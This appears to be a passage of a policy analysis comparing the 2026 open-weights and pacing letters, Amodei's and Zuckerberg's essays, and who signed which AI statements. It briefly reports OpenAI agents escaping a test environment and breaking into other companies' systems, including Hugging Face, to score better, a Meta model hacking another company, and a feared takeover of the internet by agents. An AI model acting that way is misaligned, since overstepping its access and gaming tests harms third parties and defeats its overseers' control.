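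The author would rather write the letter after seeing research that will appear "in the next few months and years". Korinek answers that the transformation may happen before then. The signatories' forecast of radically more powerful AI within ten years does not settle this disagreement, because the change could take the full ten years, which would leave time for a good deal of research, or only two.

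## How do the two sides answer each other? The open-weights and pacing letters of summer 2026

Eleven days after the economists released their statement, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Over the next seven weeks, executives and employees of the leading AI companies responded to it and to each other in letters, essays and a newspaper article. Some of these replies answer an opposing text point by point, as Gebru and colleagues did with the pause letter but few other earlier statements had done. This makes it possible to compare the points people raised with the points their opponents answered.

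### The setting

By July 2026 US officials had begun to decide which frontier models American companies could release. Anthropic had suspended its two strongest models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. Meanwhile Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems. According to the trade publication PPC Land, reports appeared around 20 July that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models.

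On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies to score better on the test. One was Hugging Face, which hosts open models for other developers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the disclosure as the latest in a series that had alarmed the industry since April.

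The incident gave people who wanted slower development an example of a leading lab losing control of its systems. It also gave people who favoured open models evidence that closed labs fail too. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, later pointed out that Hugging Face had relied on open models to repair its defences.

### 24 July: the open-weights letter

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose shared code now supports most of the internet. The signatories argue that open-weight models would do the same for AI. Startups and universities could build on a strong model without training their own, rival suppliers would keep prices down, and customers would not depend on a single provider.

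In the letter's one paragraph about danger, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a model after releasing it and cannot easily trace or reverse modified versions. Mozilla's signatories in 2023 had conceded only that people could abuse open models. The new signatories respond that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably strong models to find and repair weaknesses.

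This does not address the problem the signatories have just conceded. A modified model stays in circulation whether or not defenders have a copy of the original, and attackers can download the same weights. Defenders might also get strong models without open release. OpenAI and Anthropic had both given selected cyber defenders early access to restricted models. The signatories could reply that a selected list leaves out small companies and local authorities, but they don't compare open release with selective access.

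They then turn the safety argument against the closed labs. They write that people can breach or misuse closed models too, and that these models may "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* calls this the letter's boldest move. That week's events only partly support the argument. The models that had broken into Hugging Face were closed, but Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

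The signatories also defend distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) found this the one surprising point in the letter. It is less surprising given that a White House official had just accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3. The signatories distinguish legitimate distillation from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", but don't say which Moonshot was doing. They never mention China or Kimi K3, although Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the shock of Kimi K3 triggered the campaign.

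### 27 July: Anthropic's answer

Google and OpenAI joined the letter over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab outside it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called this awkward for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. That Monday its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on Anthropic's website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

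Amodei gives two reasons why a ban would not help. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its people. Such a government could keep its most dangerous model secret, so it hardly matters whether it also publishes weights. He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open models may be riskier here because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. But he argues that barring American businesses from using them would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

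He proposes three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He disagrees that they "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years.

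Amodei slightly overstates the claim he is answering. The signatories write that openness "may be" an important path to safety, not that it always is. His objection still applies, because they use that possibility to argue against restrictions now. But the pre-release testing he proposes would settle only part of the question. A test can show whether a model gives useful help with a weapon. Whether defenders gain more than attackers also depends on how fast software companies and health services respond, which nobody can measure in a laboratory.

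Amodei also doesn't say what should happen when a model fails. If the developer could not release it, mandatory testing would amount to a ban on that model, though not on open models as a category. If a Chinese model were already on the internet, an American regulator could do little except forbid its use in the United States, which Amodei says would not stop attackers. He acknowledges that testing would have to be global and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part, which he thinks it might do because a biological weapon would threaten China too.

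In August, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised President Trump on AI, attacked the idea of a regulator more sharply. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted that models would queue for approval while China's companies carried on. That objection is strongest against a system that tests only American models. Amodei had proposed a global system, but it does not exist.

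### 28 July: the pacing letter and Zuckerberg's article

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on the Tuesday, signed by more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems design and train their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. Industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". But competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

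On the same day, Zuckerberg argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the important question about superintelligence was who would have access to it. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reports that he wanted individuals, not "a few institutions", to hold the power and expected open access to solve many of the security problems. Semafor presented Zuckerberg's article and the pacing letter as opposing sides of a disagreement over whether AI progress should slow.

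The dates suggest a less direct exchange than that. Anthropic had called for an internationally coordinated mechanism in June, and Sam Altman said on 29 July that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's wording. Collecting a thousand signatures also takes time. The pacing letter was therefore probably under way before the open-weights letter came out, and Zuckerberg's article can hardly have been a reply to a text published the same day. Of the three, only Anthropic's post responds to a specific document, while the other two address a wider argument that had already begun.

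### Preparing to slow down

The pacing letter's signatories do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argue that a slowdown may prove necessary, and that it would have to cover companies and countries that distrust each other and would want proof that the others were complying. Methods of checking, legal permission for competitors to coordinate and agreements between governments all take time to arrange, so none would be ready if work on them began only once the danger was plain.

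Somebody who thinks a slowdown will probably never be needed can accept that reasoning, because being unprepared would be much worse than preparing unnecessarily. Dean Ball, for example, argued in 2025 that a workable ban on superintelligence would require an international body with dangerous power. He later joined OpenAI and signed the pacing letter, saying that he did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary but that having no plan for one "would be negligent". The two positions are compatible if the tools for verifying a slowdown stay modest. They may not, because inspectors would need to know what is happening inside the labs and their data centres, as they would to enforce a ban.

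Preparing for a slowdown is not entirely neutral either, because a government finds it easier to use a power it already has. It could use one intended for safety to favour a company or punish a critic. The opposite worry is that the option will never be used. The signatories name no event that should trigger a slowdown, so a company could always agree with the letter and say that the time had not come.

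The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving says, in comments collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, that nobody at a frontier lab should be doing research to make models more capable. He disputes the pacing letter's account of competition. Axios likens that account to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by racing whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone slowed. Irving replies that when the danger is great enough, stopping is in a lab's own interest even if it stops alone, and that one lab's decision to stop makes stopping easier for the others.

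OpenAI's response to the break-in offers some evidence for Irving. Altman said the company had stopped training the model involved without waiting for any agreement. But OpenAI went on developing other models. Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports the letter, wrote that Irving had not yet convinced him but that he was much less sure than he had been two weeks before.

### The two letters side by side

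| Question | Open-weights letter, 24 July | Pacing letter, 28 July |
|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | Advanced AI may end up with a few providers, and America may fail to spread it widely | AI may improve faster than people can understand or control it |
| Who or what caused it? | Reliance on closed models and the prospect of premature restrictions | Competition between companies and between countries |
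| What should be done? | Leave open models and distillation largely unrestricted, and pay for shared computing, data and tools | Develop tools for slowing development |
| Who should do it? | US policymakers | The US government, in support of an international effort |
| Why now? | America faces a choice like the one over software in the 1980s | Companies may be close to automating AI research |
| What have the signatories left out? | Biological misuse, any remedy for a dangerous model already released, Chinese models | Extinction, a trigger, who decides, open models |

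The two requests don't contradict each other, and OpenAI supported both, but they are hard to carry out together. If a strong model's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can keep improving it during a slowdown. Neither group had to take a position on the other's request, because the open-weights signatories don't discuss pace and the pacing signatories don't discuss open models.

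Of the two letters, only the open-weights letter uses the word "safety". Its signatories write that openness may be one of the most important paths to "AI safety and security", and that AI safety may depend on letting more people test and strengthen models. Mozilla's signatories had already borrowed the warning side's vocabulary in 2023. The pacing letter is a warning by AI researchers, but its signatories write instead of risks, control, security measures and oversight. Its drafters may have thought that "safety" would put off the Trump administration, but that is a guess.

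Commercial concentration is central to the open-weights letter. Its signatories fear a market with few suppliers and "single points of failure", but they do not mention the power of chipmakers or cloud companies, several of which signed. The pacing letter does not mention concentration, an omission that Zuckerberg's article and his longer August essay both exposed. Amodei worries instead about the concentration of power in the hands of an authoritarian state.

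The open-weights signatories define American leadership as wide use of AI. They write that America wins by getting AI into factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, and that its lead does not rest on "one frontier AI model". By that definition, an American hospital running a Chinese model is no great loss. Amodei measures leadership by whether democracies have stronger models than authoritarian states, which is why he cares more about chips than about weights. The pacing letter's signatories call on the US government to help organise an international effort, and they do not say that America must stay ahead.

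The omissions in the last row of the table all count as exclusions. Amodei had written about AI and biological weapons in January, six months before the open-weights letter, whose signatories mention only cyberattackers. In March, the Pro-Human declaration had called for testing before release, which would at least reduce the chance of needing to recall a model after release, when nobody can. The 2023 pause letter had included a threshold, though a vague one. The pacing letter's signatories could have asked for common thresholds based on the promises that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each made at some point between 2023 and 2025 to stop or delay development if a model became too dangerous.

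The letter also does not say who would decide to slow down. It gives "industry, government, and society at large" the option of buying time without specifying whether a company, a president, a legislature or a treaty body would make the choice. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed, said that democratic processes, not individual labs, should settle the pace, but the letter does not commit the other signatories to that view.

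### Does the pacing letter understate the danger?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the letter clause by clause. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his comments and replies to them. Soares first objected to the opening sentence, which says that AI could bring a much better future but that this "is not guaranteed". He said experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is between 2% and 20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that this was the letter's weakest sentence.

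Soares also complains about the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspects the public will take it to mean the kind of break-in OpenAI had just disclosed, while many signatories mean machines that displace humanity. Mowshowitz accepts that the phrase is ambiguous and says it had to be. Soares would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz prefers that sentence too, but thinks many signatories would not have signed a letter containing the word "stop". Soares grants much of this, calling the letter progress and thanking the people who negotiated it.

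The best evidence for Soares comes from the signatories. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the letter's website that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Drake Thomas of Anthropic endorsed the letter but put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at around 40%, and warned that his numbers changed from day to day. He would also have changed the letter's stated aim from realising AI's potential to avoiding catastrophe. Nobody knows how many signatories agree with Thomas. Ball clearly doesn't, since he expects things to go very well with moderate care.

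A text that both men can sign has to be milder than what Thomas believes. The drafters partly made up for this by publishing personal comments beneath the statement that show how worried some of the signatories are, but an official who reads only the request won't see them.

Soares objects to how the signatories frame the problem. He suggests that mild language makes it seem manageable by ordinary means, such as "security measures", which he thinks would be useless against machines that improve themselves. Mowshowitz answers that officials can agree to necessary steps first and learn later that they are not sufficient. He may be right about how officials behave, but this approach works only if they have time to learn that, and the signatories' main complaint is that there may not be enough time.

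Tim Fist, another commentator Mowshowitz discusses, raised a more practical objection, that the letter doesn't specify any intervention or contain evidence that would persuade a lawmaker. Mowshowitz thought including either would have been a serious mistake, but he agreed with Fist that the first steps should be better monitoring of the labs, more expertise in government and stricter enforcement of chip export controls.

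### Zuckerberg's essay and the charge of central control

On 10 August Zuckerberg expanded his article into *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words published by Meta. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta announced the same day that it was opening the weights of a new model. It had similarly paired the release of Llama 2 in 2023 with supporters' signatures. Chan and Ortutay (2026) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, for the Associated Press, that the essay came days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company.

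Zuckerberg is surprised that so many people who build AI talk of "doom". He does not understand why anyone who expects AI to make most people irrelevant would hurry to build it. He thinks this talk serves to promote the idea that AI is so dangerous that only "an extreme concentration of power" can make it safe. He finds that idea "inherently problematic", because trusting an absolute ruler to be kind has a poor record.

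His own account of safety starts from the fact that people want different things. He argues that no single AI could serve everyone's values, so "there is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence". In his view, safety must come from competing people and institutions that each have a powerful AI and check one another. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would win unfairly, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking and business. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay.

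This is counterframing in the strict sense, since it replaces the warning side's problem, loss of control, with monopoly. The reframing has some force because many of Zuckerberg's opponents share his fear. The pause letter objected to "unelected tech leaders", and Gebru and colleagues objected to the concentration of power. The lawyer example is weaker than it looks because judges and rules keep a court contest fair, and no judge oversees a contest between hackers and their victims. Two equally strong AI systems would balance each other only if defending were at least as easy as attacking.

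Zuckerberg believes that in software, defenders can find and repair weaknesses first. He is less confident about biology, where he says there are few precedents. He would control the physical materials, speed up the approval of new treatments, and adjust "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Amodei had argued two weeks earlier that a pandemic could spread long before a vaccine was ready. Zuckerberg does not answer that point, though the first harmful example could itself be an engineered pandemic.

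Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, makes the same objection. It also notes that the proposals closely match Meta's interests. Faster data-centre construction, fewer limits on training data and legal protection for distillation would all help the company. This overlap is a reason to check the arguments carefully, but it does not refute them. Zuckerberg's opponents have interests too, since a leader in the race gains if everyone slows down together.

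The charge of central control fits the pacing letter poorly, because its signatories do not propose that one lab or one government should own the strongest AI. The charge applies better to the restrictions US officials had placed on releases. If companies keep training models but cannot publish them, the strongest models stay within a few companies, and Zuckerberg calls labs that keep powerful models for themselves the most dangerous scenario. The pacing letter is about the speed of development, not of release. But its signatories did not say who would decide, so Zuckerberg's readers could easily imagine the worst answer.

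Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, gave the fullest reply to the objection about liberty. He argued that liberalism began when people accepted a common authority so that they could keep their freedom without killing each other. He added that uncontrolled acceleration could destroy liberty faster than any regulator, because whichever company pulled ahead might gain enormous power. He proposed that American companies form a consortium, with a narrow exemption from competition law, to share safety practices, pay for independent testing and enforce agreed delays. His answer to the question of who decides is therefore largely the industry, and he admits that the plan leaves China for later.

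Hammond's case depends on how fast he expects AI to improve. He predicts that once AI research is fully automated, advances that now take three to six months could happen every day. Mowshowitz thinks much of the dispute is about how fast AI will improve. The pacing letter's opponents picture better chatbots and medicines arriving somewhat sooner, and see no reason to delay them, while its signatories picture several years of change in a few weeks. Hammond bases his forecast partly on the recent trend in model releases, which is thin evidence for such a large claim, but the pacing letter's argument requires only that such a jump be possible.

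Zuckerberg comes close to the same conclusion near the end of his essay. He accepts that a self-improving system might find ways to get a hundred times more out of the same hardware, and so become "the singular superintelligence we fear". He hopes that several labs will reach that stage at about the same time, and that most computing power will keep serving ordinary people. If a self-improving system shows signs of harmful behaviour, he says, the labs should "coordinate and adjust appropriately". The pacing signatories say the world lacks the tools for such coordination. Zuckerberg also warns, however, that the United States could lose its lead if American releases are delayed "even by a month".

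Zuckerberg had one concrete answer to the question of who decides, at least inside his own company. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check each release against them. He acknowledges that Meta is "founder-controlled", so the arrangement lasts only as long as he allows it.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute rejected the essay outright. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as saying that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment" and that governments urgently need to bring about a pause. The institute's 2023 letter also used the word "pause", which the AI companies' employees had just avoided.

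### From "pause" to "pace"

The warning side was still using the word "pause" on 4 June 2026, when Anthropic made a proposal that Axios describes as the first explicit call by a frontier lab for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. By the end of July, the warning side was using "pace" instead. Mowshowitz counts the change among the main reasons so many people signed, while Soares calls "pace" a weasel word, and both could be right.

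Pausing means stopping work, whereas work can be paced at any speed. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared pausing to braking a car, and pacing to not fixing a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can switch it off. Ball said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". Both critics and sympathisers sometimes missed the distinction. When Senator Bernie Sanders demanded an immediate pause, for instance, he cited the signatories as people who wanted "a pause button".

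Amodei used the word "pace" to call for an actual slowdown. On Saturday 12 September, as Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, he published an essay that took its title from the employees' letter. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models, whereas the July signatories had asked only for the ability to do so. Amodei gives two reasons for going further. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as it took over more of the work of building its successors. The OpenAI break-in had also persuaded him that a more capable group of agents, equally out of control, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

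He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

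He says pacing means that companies take adequate time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it, not that companies halt training.

His essay also answers Zuckerberg's question about why anyone who fears AI would build it. He argues that if careful companies abstain, they deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He also argues that Anthropic can push its rivals to compete on safety by building AI carefully and succeeding commercially. In August he had already rejected the charge that his warnings were marketing, and said a fairer complaint was that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

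Amodei had to explain why he wanted to slow down in 2026 when he had not supported the pause letter in 2023. He says a pause "made little sense" at the time because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Studying them for that purpose, he argues, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a reasonable account of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. But it leaves out the other half of the 2023 letter, whose signatories also wanted the time for regulators, auditors and a system for tracking computing power, none of which depended on better models. Three years later the pacing signatories, Amodei included, wrote that the world still lacked the governance tools.

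His essay says the industry must slow down, but the only step Anthropic took by itself was to admit evaluators, who can verify a slowdown but not cause one. He would say that a company that slowed down alone would only lose its influence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse and that governments can change the incentives. But Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns a rival lab, had both welcomed the essay, but their support does not make Karpf's question less pressing.

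Amodei answered more fully in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. By then he was using "pace" and "pause" as opposites. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

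## Who signs which letter, and why?

Readers take the list of names on an open letter as evidence of what scientists, employees or a whole industry think. How good that evidence is depends on who signed, whether they signed for themselves or for a company, and what they thought they were agreeing to. That last point is harder to check for a letter with a thousand signatories than for Amodei's autumn essays, whose one author can be asked what he meant.

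The table shows whether twelve people and organisations signed seven of the statements. "Self" means a person signed in their own name. "Company" means an organisation signed, and in a person's row it refers to the company they run or that company's owner. "Staff" means employees signed as individuals. A dash means the statement did not take signatories of that kind. The extinction, open-weights and pacing columns follow the published lists of signatories. The columns with an asterisk rely on press reports and research, so "No" there means only that these sources mention no signature, and a question mark means they are unclear.

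| | Pause* (2023) | Extinction (2023) | SV Angel* (2024) | Red lines* (2025) | Superintelligence* (2025) | Open weights (2026) | Pacing (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Self | No | No | No | No | Company | No |
| Sam Altman | No | Self | Company | No | No | Company | No |
| Demis Hassabis | No | Self | Company | No | No | Company | No |
| Dario Amodei | No | Self | ? | No | No | No | Self |
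| Geoffrey Hinton | No | Self | No | Self | Self | – | – |
| Yoshua Bengio | Self | Self | No | Self | Self | – | – |
| Stuart Russell | Self | Self | No | Self | Self | – | – |
| Yann LeCun | No | No | No | No | No | – | No |
| Meta | – | – | Company | No | – | Company | Staff |
| Microsoft | – | Staff | Company | No | – | Company | Staff |
| Andreessen Horowitz | – | – | ? | No | – | Company | – |
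| Hugging Face | – | – | ? | No | – | Company | – |

### Heads of labs and professors

Five of the seven are warning letters. Altman and Hassabis signed only one of them, the extinction statement, which proposes no measures. Amodei signed that and the pacing letter, which calls for the means to slow down but does not ask anyone to do so yet. None of the three signed the pause letter, the red-lines call or the superintelligence statement, which all ask for limits.

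Disbelief in the danger does not explain why some well-known people did not sign the superintelligence statement. According to Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*, the organisers published comments by people who had not signed, including Altman, Amodei and Musk. Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The organisers also quoted Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division. The Center for AI Safety lists him as a signatory of the extinction statement, which he signed as head of a startup, Inflection AI.

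The lab heads have given reasons for staying off the stricter letters. Altman thought the pause letter lacked technical detail, and Amodei says that models in 2023 were too weak for a pause to be useful. Both reasons may be sincere, but lab heads have stayed off strict letters with different organisers and wording, which suggests that the demands themselves matter too. A chief executive who publicly endorses a limit will face questions about why the company has not already adopted it. By September 2026 Amodei was calling for a real slowdown, and Altman and Musk welcomed the call. But his proposal would bind all the leading companies together, and he made it in his own essay, where he controlled the wording.

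Musk is the exception, because he signed the strictest letter of 2023. He had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, the same month the letter came out. A pause on models stronger than GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI while leaving a newcomer free to catch up.

The professors show the opposite pattern. Bengio and Russell signed all four warning letters that were open to them, and Hinton signed three. Hinton did not sign the pause letter, which came out while he still worked at Google, but he signed the extinction statement within weeks of leaving. His case supports the view that employment affects who signs, since his opinions are unlikely to have changed that quickly.

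Expertise does not explain who signs which letter either. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that he was the only one of the three who had not signed the extinction statement. He also did not sign the other warning letters.

Signers also can't be neatly divided into academics and industry, because some move between the two. At least five people signed both the extinction statement and the pacing letter: Amodei, Wojciech Zaremba, John Schulman, Dawn Song and Anca Dragan. Song and Dragan signed in 2023 as Berkeley professors, but by 2026 Song was a vice president at Meta and Dragan at Google. According to Axios, sceptics and academics once led the cause of slowing AI, and co-founders and chief scientists increasingly champion it, though some of those chief scientists had been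 making the same warning for three years.

### Investors, suppliers and firms on both sides

By 3 August 2026 more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Nvidia's open-weights letter. They include chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Groq; companies that rent out computing power, such as Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave; and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and ARK Invest.

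Several signatories had also been involved in the European campaigns. General Catalyst, the venture capital firm behind the "stop the clock" letter, signed, and so did Mistral, whose chief executive had backed it. SAP and Spotify signed two years after their heads had joined Meta's letter on European data. These companies have little in common as businesses, but they have objected to restrictions on AI more than once.

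OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have all had people on both sides. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer signed the extinction statement as individuals, and the company signed the SV Angel and open-weights letters. OpenAI signed the open-weights letter and, a few days later, endorsed the pacing letter. Anthropic also endorsed the pacing letter but did not sign the open-weights one. SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the open-weights letter, but Mowshowitz called it the one company conspicuously missing from the pacing letter.

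Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) explains the division as two "competing theories of danger". Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, fear a small group of gatekeepers, while Amodei and the pacing signatories fear capabilities that spread faster than anyone can contain them. On this account, Altman wants to keep the advantages of openness and also build an emergency brake. That position is coherent, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to be on good terms with both camps, and it is impossible to tell from signatures which description fits better.

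### Meta's split

Meta has shifted since 2023, at least among its staff. The Decoder noted that no Meta executive signed the extinction statement, and LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, opposed the whole idea. On 28 July 2026 Shengjia Zhao, his successor as Meta's leading scientist, signed the pacing letter and wrote beneath it that AI was progressing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for". Song also signed, as did Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk, and about 60 of their colleagues.

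Zuckerberg's article in the *Wall Street Journal* came out the same day. He argued that if only a handful of institutions had superintelligence, they would "inevitably exercise a controlling influence over economics, science and politics" (quoted in Oreskovic 2026, *AI CEOs*). He acknowledged that governments might need to coordinate more on special cases such as biological risks.

Zhao and Zuckerberg differ on whether the world needs a shared means of slowing AI down, but Zhao did not ask for closed models and Zuckerberg did not say that AI was advancing at a comfortable speed. In September, ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported Zuckerberg's plainer answer, that each company should make sure its own technology is safe. He argued that users would abandon AI agents that did not do what they wanted, and that companies were legally liable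 for harm. 凤凰网's *扎克伯格加入AI安全论战* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same post, adds that he said Meta had delayed its Muse model by months to work on safety without asking rivals to go first. He did agree with Amodei that outside evaluators were good practice.

The comments on the pacing letter are personal. Meta did not sign or endorse the letter, so its company position was Zuckerberg's. Meta did sign the open-weights letter, but that does not mean its researchers had no concerns.

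### What the early signatories of the pause letter believed

Signatory lists rarely show why people signed. The best evidence on motives comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study by two MIT students of people who signed the pause letter early, most of whom the Future of Life Institute had approached personally before publication. The students emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. The respondents included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives from five continents.

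Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some did not think a pause was the right step. Few said they had signed because they agreed with all or even most of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but expected the letter to have public impact because of its main signatories. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe.

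Most signed to influence a particular audience. Some wanted to give developers an excuse to be careful in a market where caution put them at a disadvantage. Others hoped to alert regulators, or to get the public to look past both the hype and the science fiction. All of them thought AI was moving too fast and could not be left entirely to the free market. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, described how signatories usually decided. He said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that he had found its sentiment "on average" in line with his own beliefs.

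Signatories were often worried about problems the letter had left out. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry about the pay and treatment of outsourced content moderators in Kenya. Several respondents feared that a few companies would become more powerful than most states. Critics such as Gebru and her colleagues had attacked the letter for ignoring these problems. Some signatories agreed with them about the problems but signed anyway, and their disagreement with the critics was largely about whether a flawed text was worth supporting.

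The study cannot show how common these views were among the other signatories. Three-quarters of the people approached did not reply, those with reservations may have been the most eager to explain themselves, and the sample overrepresents MIT by design. But the finding does not depend on exact proportions. If even experts the organisers had recruited in person could sign while rejecting most of the argument, a signature is weak evidence that the signatory agrees with any particular sentence.

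A refusal to sign can mislead in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic writers on AI, did not sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. He signed the extinction statement two months later, according to Sullivan in *Fast Company*.

### What a count can mean

*Pacing the Frontier* gives the best numbers for estimating what share of a group signed, because its signatories are employees and each lists an employer. A copy of the list from 28 July has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 at smaller or less involved companies.

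That evening, the AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's workforce had signed. He searched the letter's website for each company's name and divided the number of matches by the company's employee count on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures, and the table compares them with shares calculated from the copied list.

| Company | Trask's count | Staff on LinkedIn | Trask's share | Share using the copied list |
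|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 1.9% |

Trask's counts are slightly higher than the list's. More people may have signed in the meantime, or his search may have counted some company names twice because they also appear in a job title or beneath a comment. The difference barely affects the result.

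The denominators are a bigger problem. LinkedIn counts people who list a company as their employer, which can include contractors and former employees with outdated profiles, and it misses employees who do not use the site. The figure for Google must refer to Google DeepMind, since the whole company employs well over 100,000 people. But the signatories from Google include staff from other parts of the company, such as an information security officer in its cloud business, so the numerator covers a larger organisation than the denominator. Dividing by Google's whole workforce would give a share below 0.2%.

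The share of employees who signed also depends on which employees are counted. Both the signatories and the workforce totals include recruiters and account executives as well as research scientists. Working out the share of AI researchers who signed would require the number of researchers at each company, which the LinkedIn totals don't give. If, for illustration, 2,000 of Anthropic's staff did technical work and 400 of them had signed, the share in that group would be 20%, about twice the company-wide figure. Mowshowitz makes a related point about seniority, saying that far more than 4% of the biggest names had signed.

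The ranking of the companies is more reliable than the percentages. For OpenAI's share to equal Anthropic's, one of the LinkedIn totals would have to be wrong by a factor of about three. But the ranking may reflect how safe it was to sign as much as how worried employees were. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its founders had signed, so a junior employee there risked little and may have felt some pressure to sign. A Meta employee who signed was backing a letter at odds with what Meta's chief executive had published that day. By that reasoning, a signature from Meta is stronger evidence of conviction than one from Anthropic.

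The reasons people did not sign are harder to know. More than nine in ten Anthropic employees were not on the list on the day it was published, but some may have been busy, unaware of the letter or content to let the company speak for them. The total rose to 1,224 the next day and later to 1,324, the number Willison gives. The list is therefore best read as showing that at least several hundred people at the leading companies were willing to say in public that they might need to slow down.

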